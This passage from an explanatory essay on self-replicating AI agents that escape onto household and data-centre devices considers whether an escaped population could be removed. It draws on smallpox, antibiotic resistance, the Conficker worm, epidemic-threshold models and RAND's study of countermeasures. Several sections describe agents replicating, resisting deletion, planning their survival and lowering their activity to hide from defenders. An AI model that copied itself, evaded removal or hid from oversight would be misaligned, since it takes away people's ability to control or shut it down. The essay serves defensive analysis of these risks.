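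Qwen's chain comes closest to complete self-replication, since each copy carried its own weights and made the next one. But it needed prepared targets with expensive chips, and it stopped after three steps. The worm went through more generations, but on a network that researchers had filled with weaknesses. Zhou and Freeman used the cheapest hardware, but they had one model spread a different one across the virtual devices.

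Persistence has the least evidence behind it. AISI scored it separately in 2025, and models did badly. Palisade counted a run as successful once the copy answered a request, and the five steps that Zhou and Freeman studied don't include persistence between starting the model and spreading further. An agent could pass either test and still lose every copy when the machines were restarted. In the real world, a lineage would also face owners who replace their devices and security staff who look for intruders. A high success rate in a laboratory therefore doesn't show that the reproduction number is above one anywhere else.

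Anthropic stressed that its experiments had not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. None of the other researchers' tests showed selection among lineages.

Outside experts disagree more about when AI models will self-replicate than about whether they will. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear, but considers their form and the harm they will do open questions. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027, slightly later than Zhou and Freeman. They forecast only that, by the end of 2026, a small model will be able to do what GLM-5.2 did on eight virtual devices that had no password. The model would still have to do the same on devices that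 people own and use, which may be unplugged.

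## Whether an escaped population could be removed

Unplugging a television box removes only one copy of an agent. To remove an escaped population, people would have to delete copies faster than the survivors could replace them, and the survivors might change in the meantime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect attempts at removal to produce agents that are increasingly hard to remove. Boudry expects this too, but he thinks people could live with the result.

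### How removal favours the agents that survive it

Cadotte compares the problem to chemotherapy, which can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse.

In a hypothetical example, an escaped population of a million agents triples each generation, and defenders then remove 70% of it. The population shrinks by 10% per generation, since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. But one of the million agents belongs to a resistant variant that loses only 35% of its members each time. That variant nearly doubles each generation, growing by a factor of 3 × 0.65 = 1.95.

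| Generation | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 349,000 | 795 | 349,000 |
| 15 | 206,000 | 22,000 | 228,000 |
| 18 | 150,000 | 166,000 | 316,000 |
| 21 | 109,000 | 1,230,000 | 1,340,000 |

After ten generations, almost two-thirds of the agents would be gone and only about one in 440 of the rest would be resistant, so the defenders could reasonably think the removal was working. If they counted each lineage separately, they would notice that the resistant one was nearly doubling every generation. There is about a 6% chance that the resistant lineage would die out by accident while it was still tiny.

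Removal can still succeed when selection favors resistance. A variant that loses 69% of its members each generation has an advantage over one that loses 70%, but it shrinks by 7% per generation. The defenders in the example would eliminate the population if they could remove more than two-thirds of every variant each generation.

Defenders would also do better if they removed a larger share of agents from the start, because resistance would be less likely to arise. Suppose no agent is resistant at first, but one in ten million new copies is. If defenders remove 70% of agents per generation, the population makes about 30 million copies before it dies out, and the chance that at least one is resistant is about 95%. If they remove 99%, it makes about 3.1 million copies, and the chance falls to about 27%.

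### Boudry's arms race

Boudry expects a lasting contest between feral AI and defenders, in which neither side wins for good. He considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. A new virus spreads for a while because nobody has seen it before, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders catch up long before the virus has infected every computer. This has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

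Boudry thinks feral AI would threaten humanity's survival only if one system improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond. He finds this implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. Humans are an exception, since our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that those animals were no match for people, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on our side.

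The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, while AI agents that could run their own power stations could survive without people. Predators can also exterminate prey that have never met anything like them. Brown tree snakes, which people accidentally brought to Guam, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds.

An arms race that humanity survives can also be terrible for many people. Antibiotic-resistant infections, for example, kill more than a million people a year. This would have been a good answer to the arms-race argument, but Müller and colleagues didn't address that argument in their reply to Boudry.

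### What smallpox had that an AI population might not

Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated, and he takes this as a sign of how hard eradication is. But smallpox was eradicated without vaccinating everyone, which shows that imperfect measures can be enough. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, protecting more than 80% of the population brings the reproduction number below one.

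Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it couldn't return from animals. Patients had a distinctive rash and didn't carry the virus for years without symptoms, so health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people around them. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

An escaped agent might look like ordinary software and run on many kinds of computer. Two years after the last smallpox case, health officials could be confident that no outbreak remained, but no waiting period can rule out a stored copy of an agent. The smallpox virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. If an escaped agent used open weights, thousands of people would have the main component needed to recreate it.

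Smallpox also never evolved a way round the vaccine. One likely reason is that the immune system attacks several parts of a virus at once. *Coexist or eliminate?*, a comparison of treatments for gut bacteria, similarly notes that a bacterium can escape a mixture of antibodies only with several simultaneous mutations. Defenders against AI agents could likewise use several unrelated methods together. If they tried each method only after the last one had failed, the agents could overcome the methods one by one.

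### Why antibiotics provoke resistance

Antibiotics are a much less encouraging case, because resistance often spreads between species of bacteria. If AI agents took code from one another, a way of resisting removal that one lineage discovered might spread to others too.

Resistance can also last after the treatment stops. *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* notes that many resistant strains don't become susceptible again when the drug is gone. Defenders therefore couldn't count on a pause in the clean-up to make their old methods work again.

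*Coexist or eliminate?* considers a milder approach, using antibodies that block a bacterium's toxins or stop it from attaching to the gut. The bacterium can survive but does less harm, so selection for resistance may be weaker. Some selection remains, because bacteria can change the parts that the antibodies recognise. For AI agents, this approach would mean cutting off their access to money or sensitive systems without trying to delete every copy. It would make sense if the agents did little harm without that access, but the survivors would still be there if the block ever failed.

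### Conficker, a worm that stopped evolving

Conficker is a computer worm that began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the main weakness it used. Defenders took over the addresses from which it fetched instructions, and its makers eventually abandoned it. Conficker is therefore a test of how well people can remove a population that has stopped adapting.

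The Conficker worm disappeared slowly. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over six million infected machines in 2010. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million still infected six years after defenders had neutralised the worm. It also found that the number fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

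The Register (2015) reports that the researchers found no evidence that national clean-up campaigns in countries such as Australia, Germany and Ireland had sped up removal. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. Some of the decline may have come from people buying new computers.

Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers didn't think a neutralised worm was worth removing. But their customers' machines were still vulnerable, and about 284,000 of them also carried another piece of malware, GameOver Zeus. Twelve years after *Conficker*'s release, the security company Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 detections of it a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. One infected machine can cause many detections, so this figure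 isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

The Conficker worm supports Boudry's view that people can live with malware they can't eradicate. But it is poor evidence that they could remove AI agents, because it outlasted every campaign against it even though its authors no longer maintained it and a free patch was available. It survived largely because most of the machines still infected belonged to people who didn't know about the worm or had no strong reason to act.

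### The epidemic threshold

An infection persists if it spreads fast enough compared with how fast people remove it. In a standard model, λ (lambda) is the rate at which an infected computer infects each of its neighbours, divided by the rate at which people clean infected computers. A cleaned computer can catch the infection again. The epidemic threshold is the value of λ below which the infection dies out. If every computer has ten neighbours, the threshold is 0.1.

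Real networks are less even, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed how much this matters. Let k be the number of links that a computer has, ⟨k⟩ the average of k over the network, and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. Their equations imply that

threshold = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

The square appears because a computer with many links, called a hub, is more likely to catch an infection and can also pass it to more neighbours.

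For example, in a network of a million computers where 10,000 hubs have 505 links each and all the others have 5, the average is still ten links, but ⟨k²⟩ is 2,575 instead of 100. The threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.004, so defenders would have to clean computers about 26 times as fast to eliminate the same infection.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani treated the internet as a "scale-free" network, in which a few hubs have a very large number of links. In such a network, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold approaches zero and even an infection that spreads very slowly can persist. Their review *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that the threshold also approaches zero in models where computers can't catch the infection twice.

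The same model gives a good reason to keep cleaning. In the network they simulated, where computers had six links on average, the share of infected computers for small λ is roughly

2e^(−1/(3λ))

The share of computers infected is about 7% if λ is 0.1. If defenders clean computers twice as fast, λ halves to 0.05 and the share falls to 0.25%. If they double their speed again, only about three computers in a million are infected. In a real network of a million computers, those last three infections would probably die out by chance, so the threshold is zero only in an infinitely large network.

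The model fits the history of computer viruses fairly well. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that most disappeared within two months. The rest had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks. These viruses persisted mostly because people were slow to protect their computers.

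Hubs can also help defenders. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) cites a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent a virus from spreading. In the example with a million computers, securing the 10,000 hubs would raise the threshold from 0.004 to about 0.34 if the links were random, but securing 10,000 randomly chosen computers would hardly change it.

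For AI agents, the hubs might be cloud providers and the websites where people download models and software. Protecting these would be a sensible priority, but it would be less effective against agents that searched the whole internet for vulnerable machines, because they wouldn't need to follow existing links. The model fits viruses that spread through email better than it fits such agents.

### Patching and withdrawing computing power

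Patching closes a weakness to every variant that depends on it, including variants that defenders haven't discovered. Its main drawback is delay. If agents double in number every three days and a patch takes 30 days to reach most machines, the population can grow about a thousandfold in the meantime. Many cheap devices never receive patches, and an agent that can find other weaknesses may survive after one is patched.

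Hosting companies can also stop the agents' programs or refuse to rent them computers. This works best if the agents need data-centre chips, because relatively few companies own those chips, and the owners have strong reasons to protect them. Household devices have millions of owners, and Conficker shows how hard it is to get all of them to act.

Withdrawing computing power hurts people if defenders can't tell which programs to stop. If escaped agents occupy 1% of the machines in a data centre, an operator who can identify those machines can shut down only them. Otherwise, the operator may have to shut down everything, including services that hospitals and banks rely on. Detection is therefore very valuable, even if it doesn't itself remove any agents.

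### The drastic options

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has examined what options might remain if ordinary defences failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

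One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, because the electromagnetic pulse could damage computers and power lines below. The pulse from each explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might protect many computers, but people could lose their electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

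Another option is to shut down the internet. This would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and much else, and Vermeer doubts that the shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. His conclusion applies to a very late stage. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. An escaped population that still depended on a few data centres would be much easier to remove than the one he considers.

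Governments would also have to agree on what they were fighting. In RAND's crisis exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need. A government that blamed a rival might retaliate just when it needed that rival's help to remove the agents.

### Defensive AI agents

Boudry wants "docile, well-aligned AIs" to hunt down feral ones, and Vermeer thinks AI tools look somewhat more promising than his other drastic options, though they are highly speculative. He describes two kinds:

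- "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed.
- "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Using digital vermin to remove an escaped population would introduce another self-replicating population that could modify itself and evolve. Vermeer suggests giving them a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Even a well-meant replicator can do damage. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, deleted the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded networks.

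Owners could agree to run hunter/killer AI on their machines, so it need not spread without permission. Vermeer mainly worries that an agent free enough to defeat a rogue AI may be too free for people to control, while a tightly restricted one may lose. But defenders would have far more computing power than a rogue AI. One data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have about 250 times the computing power of the two million hijacked household devices that Zhou and Freeman considered.

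That advantage would help defenders analyse the agents and prepare patches, but it wouldn't give them access to every infected machine. Judging by Virus Bulletin's records and Conficker, fixes often exist long before people use them. Defensive AI would therefore help most if device makers and internet providers could install fixes automatically, or disconnect machines whose owners did nothing. Either power would need legal limits, because a government could use it to remove software it merely disliked.

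### Agents that can plan their survival

Unlike Conficker, an AI agent might work out why its copies were disappearing, and it could then change its methods without waiting for a chance mutation. Suppose the million agents in the first example include no resistant ones, but in each generation one in every 1,000 surviving ordinary agents discovers how to become resistant. The population then never falls below about 566,000, and it passes a million again in generation 10 instead of generation 21.

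Agents that can plan could also make removal harder to measure. If they reduced their activity whenever defenders were searching, detections might fall only because the agents had become better at hiding. Defenders would need other evidence, such as unexplained use of electricity or processing power.

But defenders can study AI agents more closely than doctors can study most bacteria. If they capture a complete copy, they can run it in isolation and try thousands of ways to detect or stop it. Agents with the same weights probably share many weaknesses, so a method that works on one may work on nearly all of them. This advantage shrinks as lineages diverge, which is another reason to act early.

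### When each aim is realistic

| Aim | When it is realistic | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Defenders can find every copy, remove every variant faster than it reproduces, and prevent new releases | Smallpox |
| Suppression | Some copies survive or keep returning, but defenders can keep their numbers and harm low at a bearable cost | Computer viruses |
| Coexistence | Further removal would hurt people more than the agents do, and the agents leave people what they need | Gut bacteria |

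Eradication is most plausible soon after an escape, while there are few agents and a few cooperative companies own the hardware they run on. It is also plausible if the agents depend on a commercial model that its supplier can switch off. It becomes much less likely once they can run on household devices, and it is practically impossible to confirm if copies may be stored on disks. Even complete eradication would not stop somebody with the same weights and software from releasing another population.

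Suppression is the realistic aim if small, capable models are freely available and many devices stay unprotected. People would have to pay for patches, monitoring and removal indefinitely. Suppression would work much as it does with computer viruses if each surviving agent could do only limited harm. If a few hundred agents could cause a catastrophe, keeping their numbers low wouldn't be enough, and defenders might have to spend much more to find the last ones.

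Coexistence makes sense if the only remaining way to remove the agents is something like a global internet shutdown, and the agents are doing less damage than the shutdown would. It stops making sense if their damage grows beyond that. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real AI systems may coordinate in ways that their model of coexistence leaves out. Agents that had survived an attempt to delete them might have learned to coordinate in this way.
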